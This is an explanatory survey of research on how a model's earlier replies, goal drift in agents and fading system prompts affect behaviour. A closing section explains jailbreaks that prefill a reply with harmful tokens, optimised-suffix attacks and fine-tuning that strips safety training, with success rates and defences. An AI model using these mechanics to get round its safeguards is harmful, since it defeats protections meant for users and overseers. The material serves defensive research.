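If a model's earlier replies lower its accuracy, removing them should help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) repeated the split mathematics problems with a short placeholder in place of each earlier reply, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the original conversations, the model had invented a detail early and used it in every later calculation.

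Huang and colleagues also searched 150 real conversations for errors carried over from earlier replies. In one, the user asked for code that grouped data using a method called UMAP, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The new code kept a setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug. An AI judge found carried-over errors in about 14% of the 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote. For the 96 errors in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found none of the 96 errors in the new answers.

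So the extra text alone didn't cause these errors. The test is less informative about why the model relied on the earlier replies, because the model can't copy a faulty setting that is no longer there. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered the original conversation again. In one of its new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised for "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier ones, treating text that the researchers had inserted as its own.

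Li and colleagues used stricter controls. They replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.1. On a subset of 264 conversations, they also tried repeating the word to match the length of each original reply. The score rose by 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 with the repeated word, which again suggests that length wasn't the cause.

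The average gap between complete and split instructions in this study was about 18.6 points, so replacing the replies recovered only around a seventh of it. But this average gain combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to software tools and fell by 13.3 on code, where an earlier draft can be useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did 14.9 points worse without its replies. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change made 51% of the failed conversations succeed and 15% of the successful ones fail. The simulated user had also written its messages in response to the original replies, so some may make less sense after "Acknowledged".

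Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time to find out which replies mattered. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements made no difference, however, and about 11% made the result worse.

A reply's content evidently mattered more than its position, and early text showed no strong advantage from position alone. Replacing early replies helped slightly more than replacing later ones, but the correlation between the benefit and a reply's relative position was only −0.14. The correlation with its distance from the final message was practically zero, at −0.005.

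A failed conversation can also succeed on a second try by chance, so Li and colleagues reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations with and without edits. Replacing a single reply raised the score by an average of 8.5 points more than an unedited rerun, and replacing all the earlier replies raised it by 35.8 points more. The comparison shows that the edits had a real effect, but these were selected conversations from one model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to others.

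### A visible first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, designed an experiment that measures how much a model should have trusted its earlier reply, which none of the experiments above does. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message then reported another model's answer and that model's accuracy, and asked for a final choice. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could decide whether its answer agreed with the first one, disagreed with it or was missing. They left the first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

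Most of the experiments used Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. When the advice gave no answer and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer.

Some loyalty to a first answer is reasonable if the model was confident in it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore recorded the probability the model gave to its first choice and used Bayes' rule to work out what its final confidence should be. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses a. If b is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of choosing a, and if a is right, a 70% chance. The model's confidence in b should then be

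$$P(b \mid \text{advice } a) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The next table shows how far, on average, the model's confidence in its first choice was from this ideal. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

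When the model's answer was hidden and it received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right. Showing the model its own answer made it too confident. Sensible updating can't explain that increase, because the answer added no information beyond the confidence that the calculation already included.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. With the first answer hidden, the model's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In the example, it would fall from 80% to about 37% instead of 63%. Agreeing advice changed its confidence by only 1.1 times the correct amount. When the model could see its first answer and the advice disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out.

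The excess loyalty appeared only when the visible answer counted as the model's own, so anchoring alone doesn't explain it. In people, anchoring means that an early number or answer pulls later judgements toward it, even when it comes from an unreliable source. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible first answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model departed from the visible answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

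The researchers tested the model on an easier task that it could do perfectly, choosing which of two numbers is even. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. The model must therefore have used the question again rather than just copying its first answer. Still, averaged over all types of advice, it kept the plainly wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

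A third control used invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The model again changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was not (33.2%). This rules out the idea that the first answer persisted only because it was in the context while the relevant knowledge was stored in the model's weights.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also more likely to keep their answers when they could see them. These are all older models choosing between short options, and newer ones may differ. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß) studied how models respond when a user tries to correct them on mathematics questions. Some models hardly ever accepted a correction, even an appropriate one, while others were easy to manipulate.

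### Taking over from a drifting agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with software tools, and its record of past actions grows with each step. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new agent continues the mistakes in a record it takes over. In a simulated investment fund, the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while outside messages urged it to care about pollution instead. The researchers scored drift from the assigned goal on a scale of 0 to 1. If the agent has invested all its money, the score is the share of that money in stocks that go against the goal.

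Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models essentially did not. The newer models then received the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued it for 10 steps.

- Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it.
- The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it fully.
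- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

A new agent can have a nonzero score right after the takeover even if it is pursuing the right goal, because it inherits a portfolio full of the wrong stocks and has to sell them. In a related test, the system prompt required the agent to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. Most of the newer models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. Most models drifted less when the first phase lasted 16 steps, so a longer record of the old behaviour may be harder to overcome.

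This behaviour could be partly reasonable if the prompt doesn't say what to do with existing stocks, since an agent might infer from the record that it should keep them. Menon and colleagues therefore tested prompts with and without an explicit requirement to use the whole budget, including the stocks the agent already held. The requirement made the largest difference for GPT-5-mini, which then followed the goal perfectly. Most other models drifted about as much as without it or slightly less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of the drift only in GPT-5-mini.

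A general tendency to obey the system prompt over the user doesn't explain the differences either. When the researchers put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, the two GPT-5 models always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, yet was among the models that drifted most after a takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the user but did better with some of the inherited histories.

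In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt at the start of the context to make reducing emissions the goal, and the model continued from its own record. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude when it reasoned first. In the models that didn't switch, past behaviour outweighed the new instruction, whereas an advantage for early text would have favoured the instruction because it came first.

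The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to prioritize insured patients over uninsured ones, while messages urged it to prioritize by medical need instead. When models took over a history from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models may also have been biased toward one of the goals.

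When a model continues a bad record, it may be treating the record as its own past behaviour or as evidence of what the task requires. Telling the new agent that another system made the earlier trades, as Kumaran and colleagues did with first answers, would help separate these possibilities.

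## Why system prompts lose force in long conversations, and what restores it

Models tend to follow a system prompt less as a conversation grows, even though the prompt normally stays in the context and the model can still attend to every word of it. Researchers have several competing explanations for this instruction drift.

### Scoring drift

To measure drift, researchers need an instruction that a program or a judge can check at several points in the conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. In one example, the first copy had to be very happy and the second had to reply in French. The researchers went back to each round, replaced the first copy's message with a fixed question about visiting London,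 and had the second copy answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, in this case by the probability that the text was French. Because the question was the same in every round, a falling score couldn't come from harder questions.

They wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, covering language, character, answer format, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. On average across 200 conversations, the chat version of Llama 2 70B followed its prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

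Much newer models drift too. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The system prompt told each model to play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about the school day. After every four messages, the four models rated the latest stretch of conversation for 18 symptoms, each from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. Over 28 messages, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6. A real student might also mention fewer symptoms once the friend has heard about them, so the score doesn't only measure how well a model follows the system prompt. But reminders of the persona kept the score higher, so running out of symptoms to mention can't fully explain the drop.

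### What even attention would predict

The most common explanation is dilution. As the context grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of it and gets a smaller share of attention. If a head spread its attention evenly over *t* tokens, a system prompt of *s* tokens would get a share of *s*/*t*. The table shows the share for a 200-token prompt. Its last column is for a head that gives 80% of its attention to the BOS token and spreads the rest evenly.

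| Tokens in context | Prompt's share, even attention | Prompt's share, 80% on BOS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

The last column shows that a strong attention sink can coexist with drift. The BOS token receives 80% of the attention throughout, while the system prompt's share falls to a twentieth of its initial value. The BOS token's vector is the same whatever the system prompt says, so attention to it doesn't help the model keep following the prompt.

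Trained heads don't have to spread their attention evenly. Suppose the attention scores of the prompt's tokens are higher than those of all other tokens by an amount *b*. The prompt's share is then

$$\frac{s\,e^{b}}{s\,e^{b} + (t - s)}$$

When *b* is 3.2, the 200-token prompt gets 20% of the attention in a 20,000-token context and 86% in a 1,000-token one. So a head that matches instructions well can still give them plenty of weight in a long context, while a head that attends to something else, such as the previous word, might give them almost none even in a short one.

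Li and colleagues tracked the total attention weight on the system prompt in one head of Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The weight stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the weight would also fall during a reply. For example, as the context grew from 1,000 to 1,300 tokens, the share of a 200-token prompt would fall from 20% to about 15%. The growing number of tokens therefore can't fully explain the drop, at least in this head.

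### A geometric account of the drops

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with convex cones. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members, such as all the directions between two arrows drawn from the same point. They assume that the system prompt's token vectors lie in a narrow cone and that each head's matrices keep vectors inside it. Attention weights are always positive, so any mix of these vectors stays in the cone, and so do the tokens the model writes. The user's tokens can point anywhere, so each user message may widen the cone and make the prompt's directions a smaller part of it.

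The account fits the level stretches and the drops, but it greatly simplifies real models. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks and normalisation, and it describes the directions of vectors instead of attention weights. It also implies that random user tokens almost certainly fill the whole space once they outnumber the dimensions by somewhat more than four to one. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, so this would take over 16,000 user tokens, but the model can read only 4,096 tokens in total. By the theorem used in the proof, 4,096 or fewer random vectors always fit into one half of that space.

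Attention to the system prompt is also only loosely linked to how well a model follows it. Li and colleagues measured attention in the 7-billion-parameter model and drift in the 70-billion-parameter one, and they say their measurements show only that the two declines occur together. An instruction may also keep its influence as direct attention to it falls, because later positions can carry a copy of it.

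### Imitating earlier replies

A model also reads its own past replies, and these may influence its next reply more than the instruction does. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested this with conversation histories they wrote themselves. The first user message contained an instruction, such as to start each response with the word "Indeed", and was followed by trivia questions and answers or everyday dialogue. The researchers edited every reply to follow the instruction in one version, edited every reply to break it in another, and left the replies unchanged in a third. A final question then tested whether the model obeyed, in conversations of up to 50 turns.

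All four models, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, obeyed the instruction far more often after 50-turn trivia histories with obedient replies than after those with disobedient replies, and the replies had more effect as the conversation grew. Dilution would explain almost none of this difference, because the instruction was the same and in the same place, and the histories were similar in length, averaging 4,745 tokens with obedient replies and 4,865 with disobedient ones. After an obedient history, the two smaller models did about as well without the instruction, so they must have inferred it from the replies. The instruction itself made more of a difference in the two larger models.

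Imitation can make one violation of the system prompt lead to more, because each reply that violates it becomes another example for the model to copy. Imitation may also partly explain why some models continued the goal drift they inherited from another agent, as described in the previous section.

But imitation doesn't explain all of the study's results. Robinette and colleagues also ran a test in which the trivia history was obedient except for one bad reply five turns before the final question, with the model writing the replies in between. Gemma 2 27B followed style instructions 84% of the time in 10-turn conversations, 9% in 25-turn ones and 2% in 50-turn ones, even though the 50-turn conversations included 44 obedient replies in a row. When another model rewrote each bad reply to make the history obedient again, Gemma 2's score across all instructions at 50 turns rose only from 32%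 to 40%. Repeating the instruction raised it to 76%.

Gemma 7B, by contrast, scored 55% at 10 turns and 57.5% at 50, and rewriting its bad replies helped about as much as repeating the instruction. The main reason a model fails to follow an instruction can therefore differ even between two models from the same company.

These totals also include prohibitions, such as never using the words "bomb", "gun" or "knife". A model asked to list the planets has no reason to use those words, so it will obey the rule even if the rule no longer influences it. This may be why Gemma 2's score on security and alignment instructions fell only from 65% to 58% between 10 and 50 turns, while its score on style fell much more.

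### Pressure from the user

Users can also pull a model away from its instructions, sometimes without meaning to. For example, writing in English makes a reply in English more likely, which can work against an instruction to answer in another language. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which suggests that the partner's messages somewhat influenced it. But the model also drifted when the partner had no system prompt, so drift doesn't require a competing instruction.

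A persona can also fade without open disagreement. The friend in the ADHD conversations was a sympathetic listener who asked short follow-up questions and never told the student to behave differently. Leins and colleagues suggest that training which rewards agreeable, socially expected behaviour may draw models away from a distracted, impulsive persona. They didn't test this. A test could compare such a persona with an equally detailed one that is calm and attentive, and see whether only the distracted one fades.

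### Training on short conversations

Li and colleagues think the fundamental cause is a mismatch between training and use. Developers trained the models of that time to continue texts or to give a good reply in a single exchange, but people used them for long conversations. This explanation is compatible with the others. If training rarely includes an instruction that still applies after fifty replies, nothing in it trains a head to raise the instruction's score as the context grows, or trains the model to give the instruction more weight than its own recent replies.

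Some evidence supports this view. The chat version of Llama 2 7B gave its system prompt a larger share of attention than the base version did, though the share still fell over the conversation. Leins and colleagues cite a more direct result by Abdulhai and colleagues, who trained models over whole conversations and rewarded them for keeping to their persona. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. In *Found in Conversation*, training also removed most of the loss caused by splitting instructions.

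### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, question the idea that drift keeps growing. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They describe its change from one turn to the next as

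$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where *D* is the divergence, *g* is a systematic pull that depends on the current divergence, *η* is random noise and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If the pull is upward when the divergence is low and downward when it is high, the divergence settles around a fixed level.

To estimate this level, they fitted a straight line, *a* + *bD*, to the changes between turns and found where it crosses zero, at −*a*/*b*. With illustrative values of 10.2 for *a* and −0.5 for *b*, a divergence of 10 would tend to rise by 5.2 and a divergence of 30 would tend to fall by 4.8. The level would be 20.4, which is what they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B. In one set of tests, the models played customers with a goal, such as booking a flight. In another, the models rewrote a text under fixed rules while the user made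 conflicting requests, such as asking for a more conversational style. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band in both.

The estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted line would slope downward even if nothing pulled the model back. If the divergences were independent random numbers around 20, an unusually high one would usually be followed by a lower one. The paper's formal bound also fails for strong reminders, because after enough turns it would require the distance from the settling level to be negative, which is impossible. Dongre and colleagues offer the bound only as an aid to interpretation.

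Divergence can also be stable when a model obeys poorly, as it would be if the model ignored its goal from the second turn onward. A small model differs from GPT-4.1 for many reasons unrelated to the instruction. The rewriting conversations lasted only eight turns, and the reminders in the customer conversations came at turns 4 and 7, so these tests provide little evidence about the fiftieth reply.

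In the ADHD conversations, the score kept falling to the end, but more slowly after the eighth message. About 12 of the 20 points lost in total were lost after that message, at a rate of about 2.4 points for every four messages, so roughly 8 must have been lost between the fourth message and the eighth. Leins and colleagues point out that a customer's conversation with a booking agent keeps returning to the goal, whereas their simulated friend never mentioned the persona again. Restating the task during a conversation may remind the model of it.

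The most striking evidence against drift comes from *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025). Ma and Liu gave models 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, including a project's code name and an order never to reveal a secret key. Each later message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or misleading text. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when its test ended after about 140 turns, and a DeepSeek model still had them right after 200. When a user message tried to change the code name from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

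By then GPT-4o's context held at least 56,000 words of distracting text. If the facts took up 200 of 100,000 tokens, attention spread evenly would have given them only 0.2% of the total, so the model could clearly pick them out. But at each turn the user asked for a summary or an answer that depended on the facts, and GPT-4o often repeated them word for word. When it did, the nearest copy was only one turn back, in a reply the model could imitate.

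The test also asked models mainly to report what they had been told. Leins's team found in earlier work that models can describe their persona correctly when asked and still gradually stop acting it out. A model may therefore be able to recite an instruction perfectly but no longer follow it unprompted, which would reconcile much of the conflicting evidence.

### Forcing attention onto the prompt

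If too little attention to the system prompt causes drift, raising that attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this with a method called split-softmax. After each head has computed its attention weights, the method adds up the weights on the system prompt to get a total π. It then raises π to a power *k* between 0 and 1 and rescales all the weights to match:

$$a'_{tj} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,a_{tj} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,a_{tj} & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

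With *k* at 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10% and a share of 20% becomes 45%, so the boost is proportionally largest where the prompt has lost the most. The weights still add to 1, and the proportions within each group stay the same. With *k* at 1, nothing changes.

The effect depends heavily on which group contains the attention sink. Take a head that gives 80% of its attention to the BOS token, 0.2% to the instruction and 19.8% to the conversation. If the BOS token counts as one of the other tokens, a *k* of 0.5 raises the instruction's share to 4.5%. If it counts as part of the system prompt, π is 80.2%, and the instruction's share rises only to 0.22% while the conversation's share is nearly halved. Li and colleagues omit formatting tokens such as the BOS token from their notation, so the notation doesn't show which grouping they used.

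They compared split-softmax with two other methods on Llama 2 70B. One repeats the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model twice for each token, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat p \;\propto\; p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the system prompt raises the probability of the first from 10% to 40%. With α at 2, guidance raises it to 80%.

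All three methods made the model worse at other things when applied strongly, so the researchers compared them at equal losses of accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU. At most levels of loss, split-softmax did at least as well as the other two. At a loss of about half a point, it worked best early in the conversation and repetition worked best late. Guidance was very effective in the first round but not afterward. This makes sense if the system prompt gradually stops affecting the model's predictions, because guidance can only amplify whatever difference the prompt still makes. The comparison used only five system prompts.

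Robinette and colleagues tried a more drastic version, which they call instruction-guided attention. Each head computes one output from the instruction's tokens alone and another from the rest of the context, then combines them in fixed proportions:

$$o = 0.6\,o_{\text{instruction}} + 0.4\,o_{\text{context}}$$

However long the conversation gets, the instruction keeps 60% of the mix. In the test with one bad reply, this method raised Gemma 2 27B's average score from 46% to 83%, the largest gain of any method tried. It lowered Gemma 7B's score from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often avoided answering. Both attention methods require access to the model's internals, so users of a closed model can't apply them.

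### Reminders

Anyone can add a reminder to a conversation. Robinette and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder, each added when a program detected a reply that broke the instructions. They averaged the scores over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns.

| Response to a bad reply | Added tokens | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Repeat the instruction | 30 | 63.3% | 77.6% |
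| Explain the mistake and repeat the instruction | 50 | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| The same, with a corrected reply | 80 | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Replace the bad reply in the history | Not fixed | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| Summarise the conversation, then repeat the instruction | Not fixed | 61.0% | 79.4% |

Repeating the instruction took the least computation and worked nearly as well as the best method for the larger model. The last two methods need another model call to rewrite or summarise. The 80-token version backfired in Gemma 7B, especially for instructions that forbid a word. Explaining the mistake requires mentioning the word, and the repeated mentions seem to have made the model more likely to use it. These experiments put every instruction in a user message, so the results may not apply exactly to system prompts.

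Putting a reminder in every message is simpler because it doesn't require detecting bad replies. All four models did best when every user message stated the instruction and the earlier replies had followed it. Longer instructions add more tokens. Repeating a 30-token rule in 50 messages adds 1,500 tokens, but repeating a 2,000-token system prompt adds 100,000, and all of that text competes for attention with the rest of the conversation.

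A few reminders can also help. When Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated level of divergence fell from 20.4 to 17.6. An AI judge's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, improved by 0.2 to 0.6 points across the three models. In some cases the divergence began to rise again in later turns.

### When to remind, and of what

Leins and colleagues varied the timing and content of reminders separately in 1,200 conversations. On the fixed schedule, the model got a reminder after messages 8, 16 and 24. On the adaptive schedule, it could get one after messages 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, but only if its score had moved by more than about 4.3 points from its first value. One kind of reminder was two general sentences about staying in character, and another repeated the whole persona. For a third kind, a separate model compared the latest symptom ratings with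 the first ones and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply.

| Reminder | Schedule | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | Adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
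| Whole persona | Adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific corrections | Adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Adaptive timing had no reliable advantage over the fixed schedule, and it used more reminders. The median conversation received four or five general or whole-persona reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Adaptive reminders also come only after drift is measurable, so some drift has already happened by then.

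The content of the reminder mattered more. The 87% figure applies only to the period after the eighth message, when reminders could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific corrections and 19.9 without reminders, so the corrections reduced the drop by about 61%. This result may overstate the method's benefit, because the model that wrote the corrections saw the same 18 symptom ratings that determined the score. Its corrections could have improved the student's questionnaire score without making the persona more convincing. The method also requires many extra model calls, with ratings from four models after every fourth message and another call for each correction.

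On the fixed schedule, the benefit of a reminder wore off quickly. When a reminder came between two ratings, the score changed by an average of −0.6 points with the general sentences and +0.8 with the whole persona. When none did, the score fell by about 5 points on average with either kind, although that average includes the steep drop at the start. Five scheduled reminders helped only slightly more than three. The researchers deleted each reminder after one reply, so if a reminder stayed in the context, its effect might last longer.

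### Rebuilding the context around the instructions

The opposite approach is to shorten everything else. If a program cuts a 20,000-token context to 2,000 tokens and keeps a 200-token instruction, the instruction's share of evenly spread attention rises from 1% to 10%. Cutting the context also removes many of the old replies that the model might imitate, but it could remove the instruction as well.

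Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, avoid this by treating standing instructions separately. A small model checks each user message for rules that apply to the rest of the conversation, such as to begin every answer with the letter "o". The system keeps messages with such rules in a permanent section at the front of the context. It measures how similar each of the other past exchanges is to the current question, then includes the most relevant ones in full, keeps only the user's words and a compressed reply for moderately relevant ones, and leaves out the rest.

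The main tests used Mistral 7B. In conversations of more than 60 turns, a GPT-4 judge gave the system 7.36 out of 10, compared with 6.32 for the same model with the full history. The average response time fell from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds because the model had much less text to process. Keeping only the last five exchanges scored 5.03. In two-turn conversations, the system did not help: it scored 8.49, against 8.54 without it, and was 12% slower. In conversations of 5 to 12 turns, it raised the scores of three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by 7 to 11%. None of these models is close to the size of a current commercial model.

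Without the permanent section, the score for following standing instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A rule about the letter "o" has no similarity to a question about sports, so a search by topic will almost never retrieve it. A program that trims the history therefore has to protect instructions. Both versions tested here trim the history, so the comparison doesn't measure how much better the system follows instructions than a model that reads everything.

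The system prompt is at the start of the context, not next to the latest question. An instruction there can evidently still work well if the text after it is short and relevant.

### Steering from outside the context

Another remedy is to process the instruction separately, so that it doesn't compete with the rest of the conversation for attention. *DIAL* (2026) describes an adapter, a small added network that reads the instruction and changes the residual stream in one layer at every token, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The adapter's own attention covers only the instruction and the 16 most recent vectors it has edited. If that attention were spread evenly, a 200-token instruction would receive about 93% of it, whether the conversation was 1,000 or 10,000 tokens long.

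The researchers trained the adapter to reproduce the effect of classifier-free guidance at different strengths. The adapter needs only one run of the model per token, instead of the two that guidance needs. In one widely used serving program, Gemma 2 9B ran at 96 to 99% of its normal speed with the adapter and at 41 to 86% with guidance. Training an adapter for general instructions took between 30 and 150 hours of processor time, depending on the model. The six models tested had 1.2 to 14 billion parameters.

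The adapter works best alongside the written instruction. On a test of checkable instructions in single replies, Gemma 2 9B followed all the requirements in 72.8% of cases with an ordinary prompt, 53.8% with only the adapter at its strongest setting, and 76.9% with both. The adapter conveys general qualities such as tone or letter case much better than exact details. When an instruction required a particular word at a particular place, the model succeeded 89.5% of the time with a prompt and 10.5% with the adapter alone. A company that needs a chatbot to give an exact legal notice would still have to put the wording in the context.

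*DIAL* also reports an advantage in multi-turn conversations, although the adapter was trained only on single replies. An instruction given once tends to lose its effect as the conversation grows, but the adapter reapplies it at every token.

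## What early tokens mean for jailbreak resistance

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on early tokens, mainly those at the start of the model's reply. The context begins with a BOS token and usually a system prompt. Each reply begins later, right after an assistant header, and the distance between the two grows with every message. The main attention sink is at the start of the context, so findings about it don't automatically apply to the start of a reply.

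### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training at the time mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. They called this "shallow" alignment. When they gave 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

One experiment tested the effect of a refusal's opening words on their own by adding them to the start of replies from base models, which have no safety training. Without the added words, one base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When every reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure was 2.1%. In the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text rarely moves from an apology like this to detailed help, so a model that has only learned to continue text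 will usually continue the refusal.

Qi and colleagues then measured where in a reply the chat and base versions differed. For a harmful answer to each request, they compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

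The probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* is a product of two parts:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where *h*₁ is the first token and *h*₍>1₎ is the rest. Suppose the first part is 0.5 and the second is 0.8, so the harmful reply has a probability of 0.4. If training lowers the first part to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the probability falls to 0.0008 and the model looks safe. But if the first token is already there, the rest still follows with a probability of 0.8.

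Training included little that would change how the model continues a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, few harmful continuations remain to penalise.

### Teaching a model to turn back

One type of jailbreak exploits this by making the reply start as if the model were complying. To test a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 examples of harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful. The table shows how often the model went on to give a harmful answer, depending on how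 much of one its reply already contained.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against jailbreaks that don't supply any of the reply. The success rate of attacks that add computer-optimised text to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model became slightly less useful, with a judge preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

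### Protecting the first five tokens

The other remedy is for fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on their own data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can quickly undo safety training, and Qi and colleagues found that it changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens of a reply. They therefore reduced the training signal at each token as the new model moved away from the original. The signal is multiplied by

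$$w_t = 2\,\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{new}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the example reply. At the start of fine-tuning the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. As the new model makes the token more likely, the weight falls, and it falls faster when *β* is large. Qi and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token becomes ten times as likely, its weight drops to 0.02 with a *β* of 2, but only to 0.89 with a *β* of 0.1.

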